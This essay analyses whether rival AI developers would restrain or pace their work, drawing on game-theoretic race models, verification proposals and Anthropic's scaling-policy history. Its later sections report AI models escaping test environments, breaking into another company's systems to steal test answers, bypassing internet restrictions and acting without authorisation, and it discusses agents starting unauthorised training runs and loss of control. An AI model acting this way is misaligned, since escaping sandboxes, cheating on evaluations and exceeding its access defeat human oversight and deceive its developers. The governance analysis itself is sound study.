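# Whether AI developers would restrain themselves, and the case for mutual transparency instead

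## What restraint, transparency and verification mean for AI development

A handful of competing companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People who study AI governance (how companies, states and international bodies control the technology) disagree about whether any of these companies would limit its own work for safety. Many argue that none will before a plateau, a point after which further effort adds little capability or advantage over rivals. Some of them conclude that rivals should let each other see what they are doing, either in place of limits or to make limits possible.

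A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. The leading American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The best-known Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The US and Chinese governments can each compel the companies on their own soil, but not those in the other country. Independent evaluators, such as the American nonprofit METR, test the companies' models and sometimes see more of their work than the public does.

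### How developers build a frontier system

A frontier system begins as a neural network, which is software containing a very large set of numbers. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips adjust those numbers over weeks or months until the network predicts text and other data well. Engineers call this first stage pretraining. In the next stage, post-training, they reward the system for completing tasks and following instructions. The finished numbers are the model weights, and whoever has them can run the system. Running it, which is called inference, also takes chips. "Compute" means both the chips and the calculations they perform.

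The chips sit in data centres, some of which draw as much electricity as a town. Research staff supply the algorithms, the methods that determine how much capability a given amount of compute produces. They test new ones in small experiments before the company pays for a full run. A developer could hold back any of these inputs, but outsiders can observe some far more easily than others.

| Ingredient | What a developer could hold back | What an outsider could observe |
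|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buy fewer, or move some from research to serving customers | Sales and deliveries, because few firms make them; a count on site |
| Data centres | Build fewer or smaller ones | Buildings, power draw, heat, network traffic |
| Training runs | Delay, shorten or cap them | Little from outside; with access, logs of what the chips did |
| Research staff | Hire fewer, or move people to safety work | Hiring and publications; more through interviews and whistleblowers |
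| Algorithms | Leave some lines of research alone | Very little, unless someone publishes or leaks them |
| Model weights | Keep them from customers, or from the company's own researchers | How a released model behaves; hardly anything about an unreleased one |

Compute is the easiest of these to monitor because the hardware is bulky and frontier work needs so much of it. The compute used to train frontier systems has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that power draw, heat and network traffic give some clues to what a data centre is doing.

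Power consumption and similar signs may not be enough to catch a state that wants to deceive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says it would be difficult to identify a training run from these signs alone. Inspectors can learn more if they have access to the data centre. It can keep a register of its chips' work, and inspectors can re-run a sample of that work on machines that both sides trust. The work may be secret, however, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of the same research recommends including some checks that expose no code, weights or training data.

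Algorithms are much harder to police, since an improvement may be a few lines of code or an idea in someone's head. Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, adds in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that every algorithmic advance makes any compute that remains outside the rules more powerful. A cap on compute would therefore become less restrictive over time unless the parties kept lowering it.

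### Unilateral, conditional and coordinated restraint

Voluntary restraint means that a developer or state limits its own AI development without a law or treaty forcing it to. Unilateral restraint continues whatever rivals do. With conditional restraint, the developer or state promises to limit development only if rivals verifiably do the same. Coordinated restraint means that several parties slow down together, either by agreement or because a government requires it. A slowdown required by a government may be voluntary restraint by the state, but not by the companies that have to comply.

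How much a developer loses through unilateral restraint depends on its position in the race. Carlsmith describes "burning a lead", in which a developer that is ahead uses its lead to do safety work without falling behind. This works only for as long as the lead lasts. A developer can also drop out of the race and accept that others will pass it, but those others go on creating the risk it wanted to avoid. These limits explain the complaint in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone", and the industry's preference for proposals that depend on everyone joining in.

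Under the "if-then commitments" described by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, a developer whose model has a certain dangerous capability delays its work until certain safeguards are in place. Because the condition concerns the model, such a commitment is unilateral rather than conditional restraint, unless the developer writes in an exception for what rivals do. Some proposals change from one type to the other. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and proposes policy, wants an immediate pause in AI research and development to show China that the offer is serious (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Negotiations would follow, and the work would resume only if they failed and China seemed determined to race.

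Conditional restraint can work only if each side would rather hold back when it knows the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, neither side would, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. Carlsmith, who uses the older name "stag hunt", illustrates the difference with made-up odds for two countries that could build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you lower the risk by rushing too. But rushing when the rival is holding back would raise the risk by 40 percentage points, and being first may well not be worth that. Each side's choice therefore depends heavily on what it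 believes about the other. Carlsmith says the model doesn't apply if one side thinks the danger is imaginary, because that side will race in any case.

### A pause, pacing and a limit on one activity

A pause stops some or all AI development for a time. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve, without necessarily stopping development. The term became popular in 2026, when several company leaders called for a slowdown, but people use it in different ways. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He means that companies should take adequate time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and build safeguards, and that outside evaluators should confirm they have done so. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,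 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level arrive within a given jurisdiction.

A company whose safety work already fit its schedule could meet Amodei's definition of pacing and still reach every level of capability on the day it had planned. That company would not be pacing its development under the definition from Lifland and colleagues.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts possible pacing mechanisms into input limits (less compute for AI research), safety gates (standards a developer must meet before continuing) and speed limits (a cap on progress in a given period). He also distinguishes pacing from safety law in general. A country could slow frontier AI development without requiring any particular safeguard, just to give cyberdefenders and legislators time to catch up.

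A developer that limits one activity can continue the rest of its work. Anthropic has announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. During that time, it can still train other models and use the new one for other purposes. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost worthless. He compares it to a driver near a precipice in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. The arithmetic supports his view, since the waits would total twelve weeks over six generations of models.

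### Hard cases

A developer that delays a model's release can still use the model internally and train its successor, so the delay restrains deployment but may not slow development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) made a similar point about OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had slowed some releases, and OpenAI had also paused some work, but "neither is stopping". Some delays are also involuntary. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls made Anthropic suspend its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and that the government forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

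A training halt after a security incident counts as voluntary restraint if the company stops of its own accord. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). But any firm has selfish reasons to stop and repair a system that has escaped its controls, so such a halt is weak evidence that a developer would accept falling behind rivals for the sake of safety. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks is somewhat better evidence. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports Amodei's account that no incident prompted the delay and that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, though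 this is the company's own description of its motives.

A developer slowed by a chip shortage is not restraining itself, because it would go faster if it could. But a rival that sees only slower progress cannot tell a shortage from a choice, so it cannot predict what will happen when the chips arrive. Commercial strategy can also look like restraint. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested moving more of the company's compute from research to inference. This would be an input limit in form, though Leicht notes that cynics might attribute it to Meta being better at products than at breakthroughs.

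### Transparency, verification and limits

A transparency measure lets outsiders or rivals see how AI is being developed. Verification means checking that a party's declarations are true or its promises kept, without relying on trust. A limit is a commitment not to do something. Proposals often combine the three, but each can exist without the others.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its safety and security practices align with Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The document provides transparency, but publishing it did not limit what the company could train, and readers cannot tell from it whether staff follow the practices described.

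The public learned of Anthropic's six-week delay only when Amodei revealed it. The delay may have made Anthropic's next model safer, but it could not have reassured a competitor that did not know about it.

Verification is possible without transparency or restraint. For example, two governments could confirm a claim that a model scores below a certain mark on a test of weapons knowledge by running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. This would not leak either side's secrets or reveal how the developer had trained the model, and no rule would have to forbid a higher score. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions soon but warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

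They also treat verification as a matter of degree, in that it gives one party greater confidence that another is keeping to the rules. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods, some of which need little or no access to the country under suspicion. The hardest thing to rule out is a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from inspectors in breach of an agreement. Even an honest report on every declared data centre can't rule out undeclared ones, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for secret buildings.

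Embedded evaluators combine transparency with verification. They are independent assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as employees. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's plan, which would give them an office, a badge and a company laptop. Evaluators can check whether the company keeps its promises, but they can check compliance with a limit only if the company has promised one.

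### Why automated AI research made the question urgent

Automated AI R&D means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which each generation helps build the next. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of this loop. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies had already asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

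Some experts thought the alarm was overdone. Scientific American reported that Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained of a "hype train" after Anthropic published a report on the subject in June. But concern does not depend on a runaway intelligence explosion. Leicht argues that AI-assisted research could outpace institutions well before that, since passing a bill may take longer than building a new generation of models, and much can go wrong between quarterly reports.

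Automating AI research gives developers more to lose by holding back, because a developer that stops using its best model for research also loses the improvements that model would have made to the next one. Public releases also become a poorer guide to a rival's position, since a model can speed up research for months before any customer sees it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers build tools to catch their own AI agents misusing compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. If agents did this, a company could break an agreement without anyone on its staff having decided to, and an inspector who interviewed only the staff might never find out.

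## The argument that rivals will not hold back before a plateau

Automated research makes it more expensive to stop, so developers may go on racing until there is little left to win. This argument has no standard version. People tend to assert one or two of its steps, and some who accept most of them reject the conclusion. In order, the steps are:

1. A lead in AI is very valuable.
2. A rival would use any pause to catch up or pull ahead.
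3. Neither side can see whether the other has stopped.
4. While capability keeps rising, the prize keeps growing.
5. Developers and states will therefore restrain themselves only once the gains flatten.

### Who holds which premise

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asserts the first premise. It predicts that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Vice President Vance has asserted the second, warning that Americans who paused for safety might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes both statements in order to attack them.

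Amodei comes closest to stating this argument in full in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He calls the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He sees no enforcement mechanism that could persuade them to stop, and he thinks AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very hard to restrain at all.

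Even so, Amodei does not accept the conclusion. In the same essay he proposed denying autocracies advanced chips for a few years, so that democracies could use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. By September he wanted companies to pace their work, even though he said progress was speeding up. The employees who petitioned Washington for the means to pace AI also accept the second premise but not the conclusion. According to Axios, they say "intense competitive pressure" prevents each lab from slowing down alone.

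Hunter Ash came closer to the whole argument when he wrote in a social media post, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." He added that a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes him as its main target. Both Ash and Amodei complain about enforcement, which is a different problem from the one in the third premise, because a country may see that its rival is cheating and still have no way to punish it.

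### Three meanings of "plateau"

A plateau can mean a technical slowdown, in which more compute and research no longer add much capability. It can also mean that rivals are about equally capable and neither expects to get far ahead. A third meaning is that capability keeps rising but gives its owner no more power over others, perhaps because both sides can already defend themselves.

A technical slowdown makes restraint easier only if it also limits what a leader can gain. If one country reached the plateau years before anyone else, it could dominate the others in the meantime. Conversely, models could keep getting better at mathematics for decades while the military balance stayed the same.

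Scholars disagree about whether parity between rivals encourages restraint. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause, and say the temptation to race is greatest when neither is ahead. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, writing in Lawfare, argue that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because cooperation would let both countries get powerful AI at about the same time and so preserve the balance of power.

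The equations in the appendix to Roussel and colleagues' paper partly support Goldstein and Salib. Suppose a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the loser gets nothing, and there is little technical uncertainty. At exact parity, neither side wants to break a mutual pause if a catastrophe would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If one side is far enough ahead to have a 73% chance of winning when both behave alike, that threshold rises to about 2.8, because the side that is behind has more to gain by racing while the leader waits. Parity may therefore make a pause easier to keep, provided both sides fear a catastrophe enough to want the pause.

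### A game with one changing payoff

A small game shows what a plateau would change. Two rivals each choose whether to hold back or race. Each gets 4 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets T (for temptation) and the other gets 0. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning works for similar ones.

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth Tp + 2(1 − p). Holding back is at least as good when 4p ≥ Tp + 2(1 − p). For any T below 6, this simplifies to:

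p ≥ 2/(6 − T)

| T, the payoff for racing alone | How likely the rival's restraint must be | Type of game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No probability is high enough | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 100% | Borderline |
| 3 | 67% | Trust dilemma |
| 2 | 50% | Trust dilemma |

The two kinds of dilemma meet at T = 4, where racing alone pays exactly as much as joint restraint.

A plateau lowers T. While capability is rising fast, a developer that races alone might gain a permanent advantage over its rival, so T could be 5. After gains flatten, it would lead by only a few months before its rival caught up. If that brings T down to 3, a two-thirds chance that the rival is holding back is enough to justify holding back too.

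The conclusion follows if T is above 4 today and only a plateau can lower it. Supporters rarely show either. When they say that a lab would lose too much by stopping alone, they are describing the payoff of 0, which is the same in both kinds of dilemma. Axios calls the labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while a lab that slows alone risks defeat. Both are also true in a trust dilemma. The labs are in a prisoner's dilemma only if a lab would gain by racing even after all the others had stopped.

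Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, give a fuller version of the argument in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme to build AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost from the extra danger. Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, and that coming first is worth 10 more than coming second. Accelerating then brings an expected gain of 3, before subtracting the shared cost. If that cost is below 3, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 3, mutual restraint is stable once they reach it, but so is a mutual race.

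In this model, a plateau would shrink the gap between first and second place. Greater danger would affect the countries' choice in the same way, even without a plateau.

### How much a lead is worth

Arbel and Tokson think politicians badly exaggerate the value of a lead. The race to the Moon ended when someone landed there, but competition in AI has no finish line. A country's lead would be temporary unless it conquered its rival, destroyed the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatened it into submission. Arbel and Tokson say that politicians who mean this by "winning" should admit it.

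They also argue that knowledge leaks too quickly for anyone to stay far ahead. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Companies can also copy a rival by distillation, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

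Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips, have lasted for decades because they depend on industrial capacity and practical know-how. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, public access to models and staff poaching.

If they are right, T is already low and nobody has to wait for technical gains to flatten. But automated AI R&D could turn a short lead into a decisive one. A four-month lead matters little while everyone improves at the same speed. If AI made the leader's research ten times faster, the leader would make more than three years of progress, at the old pace, in those four months.

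Arbel and Tokson reply that such a lead would last only if self-improvement brought exponential returns. They expect hardware and electricity to become the bottlenecks, and returns in AI have diminished with scale so far. These are reasonable grounds for doubting runaway growth. Their examples of fast copying are weaker evidence, because they come from a period when people did most of the research and companies soon released their best models. A leader that kept its best model for internal research would give rivals much less to copy.

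Participants who overestimate the value of a lead can keep a race going. According to Lawfare, they think whoever wins will "rule the world". Arbel and Tokson worry that this belief is self-fulfilling, since each country sees the other's spending as hostile and so has a reason to spend more.

### What a rival would do with a pause

Leaked knowledge also complicates the second premise. If Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, an American pause would slow them too. *America First*, a Substack essay, asks whether the US could set the pace of AI progress alone, since its author believes no other country can produce a frontier model. The case for coordinating with China depends on the assumption that China might otherwise overtake the US.

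Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reported in January that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said China was just months behind. A country that is months behind may be about to overtake, or it may be following closely and copying. Arbel and Tokson's own account suggests a mixture, since they say o1 moved the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate rather than follow. The United States might therefore lose less ground in a short slowdown than the premise implies, but it would probably lose its lead in a long one.

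Much of what people call slowing down is also far milder than a pause. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that safety rules would affect the American lead so little that it is unclear whether they would shrink or extend it. This may well be true of testing and reporting rules, but that gives little reason to expect the same of a year without frontier training.

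The premise is stronger for companies in the same country. They hire from the same pool of researchers, and Arbel and Tokson note that the companies swap places on the performance rankings every month or so. A company that stopped for half a year could expect several others to pass it. However, a single government can bind all of them at once. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said he could not slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He said that if those adversaries could not get the chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work it out.

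The third premise, that neither side can see whether the other has stopped, is only partly true. Outsiders can spot a large data centre but can seldom tell what its chips are doing, so a country can more easily see that its rival could be racing than that it has stopped. Inspections could change this. In the game they would raise p, which helps when T is below 4. When T is above 4, even knowing for certain that the rival is holding back does not help unless cheating also carries a penalty. Abraham and colleagues consider a penalty in which a country that accelerates permanently loses the other's cooperation. This threat can work only if the other country can detect the cheating.

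### The danger may grow with the prize

The fourth premise leaves out part of what happens as capability rises. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two assumptions that supporters of a race make: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that, on those assumptions, a race is dangerous at every stage.

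The first danger is war. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the rival finishes. It might hold off if it failed to see what was at stake, but then it would not be racing either. Secrecy might also prevent an attack, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. If the power held off because it thought it could win, the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

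The second danger is that the winner loses control of what it has built. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would also threaten its own makers. To gain such an advantage before others caught up, the system would probably have to improve very fast, and methods of control might not improve as quickly. Finally, even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, so a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

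Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states are in a trust dilemma. They add that verification "could be far from perfect" and still make cooperation possible.

How confident a country must be that its rival will hold back depends on the payoffs and risks it sees. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. A country with those payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But they also imagine an American government that sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. This government regards loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too, and few inspection systems could provide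 that much confidence.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how large the danger must be before the game changes. W is the value of winning, D is the harm of a catastrophe, and q is the chance that whoever builds superintelligence causes one. If neither side builds, each gets 0. A country that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q is greater than W/(W + D). The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. The harm of losing the race does not appear in the formula because it matters only when the other side builds.

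The essay notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. Yet both run companies that are still racing. Their behaviour alone cannot show whether they value winning more than the essay's author does, or are in a trust dilemma and expect everyone else to continue.

### Why states might race anyway

Racing is the best strategy in some models because they leave out the danger or treat it as unavoidable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that each country wants to maximise its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows a country down, so any country that pauses alone loses. But the countries' goals don't include avoiding a catastrophe, so the model cannot show how a government that feared one would act.

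*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a catastrophe in its model of the AI race but finds that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to race. In the model, waiting does not reduce the chance of disaster, so the harm is the same whether a country races or waits. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that waits survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

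The disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is therefore a factual one about whether the danger would fall if both sides waited. Carlsmith's example of two countries assumed that it would. That assumption is plausible if researchers can use the extra time to make AI safer, or if inspectors can keep everyone else from building it. If a third country would build it anyway, waiting would achieve much less.

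A government may also doubt that the danger is real. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), if no disaster occurs, two players who both choose unsafe development earn more than two who both choose safe development, in a ratio of 68 to 59. Both players then prefer the race, so they face no dilemma. Joint safety becomes the better choice only when unsafe players run more than about a 13% risk of losing everything.

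Some American officials seem to think the danger is small enough to justify racing. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control is growing and that a pause may be closer to states' self-interest than critics assume. But public alarm doesn't always sway the people who make the decision, and part of their evidence is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump rescinded soon after taking office.

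The number of players also matters. Suppose that T is 3, so restraint needs a two-thirds chance of success, and that one defector is enough to ruin it. If a developer has one rival who is 90% likely to hold back, restraint is clearly the better choice. But if it has five such rivals acting independently, the chance that all of them hold back is only 59%, and racing is better. Roussel and colleagues limit their model to two states because so few have the chips and talent, and they expect that additional players would make a pause harder to sustain. Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, accepts that more racers mean more danger, but Grace (2023) also points out that the winner of the race may be the AI itself. If so, a developer gains nothing by finishing ahead of the others.

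### Waiting for a plateau that may come too late

AI that improves itself might become dangerous before its gains flatten. In that case, the argument could still be correct as a forecast, because rivals might race all the way to a catastrophe. But it would be bad advice, because a government that put off restraint until the plateau would act too late for restraint to help.

Amodei, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), says that continued exponential progress is "not certain" but has a ten-year record behind it. At Davos he named some things that AI cannot easily speed up, including chip manufacturing and model training time. Hassabis doubted whether the self-improvement loop could close without people, and noted that much of natural science still depends on slow experiments. These are good reasons to expect growth to slow at some point, but they do not show that it will slow at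 a safe level. A chip shortage could hold AI at a level of ability that was already well beyond anyone's control.

A plateau would also be hard to recognise. Before o1, developers had only speculated that giving a model more computation while it answered would unlock new abilities. Its release confirmed this, and within months they were competing to build models of this new kind. A developer that remembers this has reason to keep working through any lull, in case a rival finds the next such method first. T could then stay high even while measured progress was flat.

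In the repeated-round version of Abraham and colleagues' model, cooperation depends partly on how soon the two countries expect AGI. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does both countries earn ordinary returns from the AI they have. When the prize for coming first outweighs the shared danger, cooperation is easier if AGI seems unlikely to arrive soon, so a lull would help. But when the danger outweighs the prize, each country has a stronger reason to keep to the agreement if AGI is more likely to arrive in the next round. Restraint could therefore come before a plateau, if both governments became frightened enough while capability was still rising.

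## What AI companies have done after promising to hold back

AI companies have made promises about restraint since 2023, and capability has risen the whole time, so their record is a fair test of the argument. Stopping alone counts for much more than a conditional offer or a call for regulation, because a company that stops alone gives something up whatever its rivals do. A company that offers to stop if others do gives up nothing until someone can check on the others, and one that asks for regulation gives up nothing until a government acts.

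### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known unilateral promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The policy required stronger protections against misuse and theft once a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next threshold.

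On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the promise. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that he also said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

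Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company still recommends strict standards for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition. It said it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Some safeguards for future models might also be impossible for one company to build alone. RAND has described security that could stop the most capable state hackers as "currently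 not possible". A company that promised to wait for such security would be promising to stop indefinitely, even if it had no competitors.

Even so, this episode is the best evidence for the argument in the companies' record. Anthropic gave up a unilateral promise before it had become burdensome, mainly because rivals would carry on developing AI. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The promise was therefore weaker from the start than many people thought, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on the next one.

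The new policy replaced it with three commitments about competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay its work until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may resume earlier if it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay its work until it is at least as safe as they are.
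- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will try to do so but will not necessarily delay anything.

Carlsmith calls the promise to delay while ahead "burning a lead." The promise to match careful competitors is conditional restraint, and a single careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic also admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to know which situation it is in. Companies see little of each other's unreleased work, so Anthropic may seldom have the evidence that would oblige it to wait. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has a section of commitments about competitors.

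Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that in November, within nine months of the change, Anthropic said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Under the earlier policy, the company would have had to stop if it passed a threshold of this kind without the required safeguards. Version 3.0 required tighter security, fuller internal records and risk reports with outside review, but allowed the company to continue training.

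### Offers and requests in mid-2026

Anthropic made a conditional offer on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*, its report on AI that helps to build its successors. In a sentence quoted by Lawfare, the company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" provided that rivals "at or near the frontier also did so in a verifiable manner". The word "expect" makes this a forecast, which is weaker than a pledge.

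Anthropic acknowledged that the condition would be hard to meet. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. That kind of verification took decades to develop for nuclear arms control, and training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic also warned that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Gordon Goldstein (2026) quotes these passages in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* and complains that Anthropic's analysis of how to manage the problem never mentions China. According to Scientific American, the company planned to spend the following months asking governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work in practice.

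Anthropic could make this offer whether it thinks it is in a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. A company in a trust dilemma would mean it, but one in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same offer without having to honor it, because the condition cannot be met while nobody can verify a pause.

In the same month, OpenAI published a plan that called for an international body. This was a request to governments, since the body could not restrain anyone until they created it.

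The employees' statement of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", was also a request. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (main passage reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They were not yet asking for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

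*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on the first day, has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment. Kaplan also signed, five months after explaining why Anthropic would not stop alone. His positions are consistent, because the statement says competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down unilaterally.

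### Three halts in training

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training that summer, in each case after something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two companies' first halts, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's second.

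| Halt | What stopped | Trigger | What changed before or after work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | Some training | The break-in at Hugging Face | New monitoring alerts staff within 30 minutes and pauses the work if they cannot resolve the problem in that time |
| Anthropic, several weeks, reported 2 September | Training of unreleased models | Two incidents, including unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test | A new system blocks attempts to escape a test; the company cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters |
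| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Frontier training resumed without live internet access |

According to Axios, OpenAI's August halt applied to some of its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Both companies blamed this kind of training for part of the problem, because a model can learn to cheat or cause harm if doing so earns rewards. Continuing might have produced more models with the same fault, so both had a practical reason to stop.

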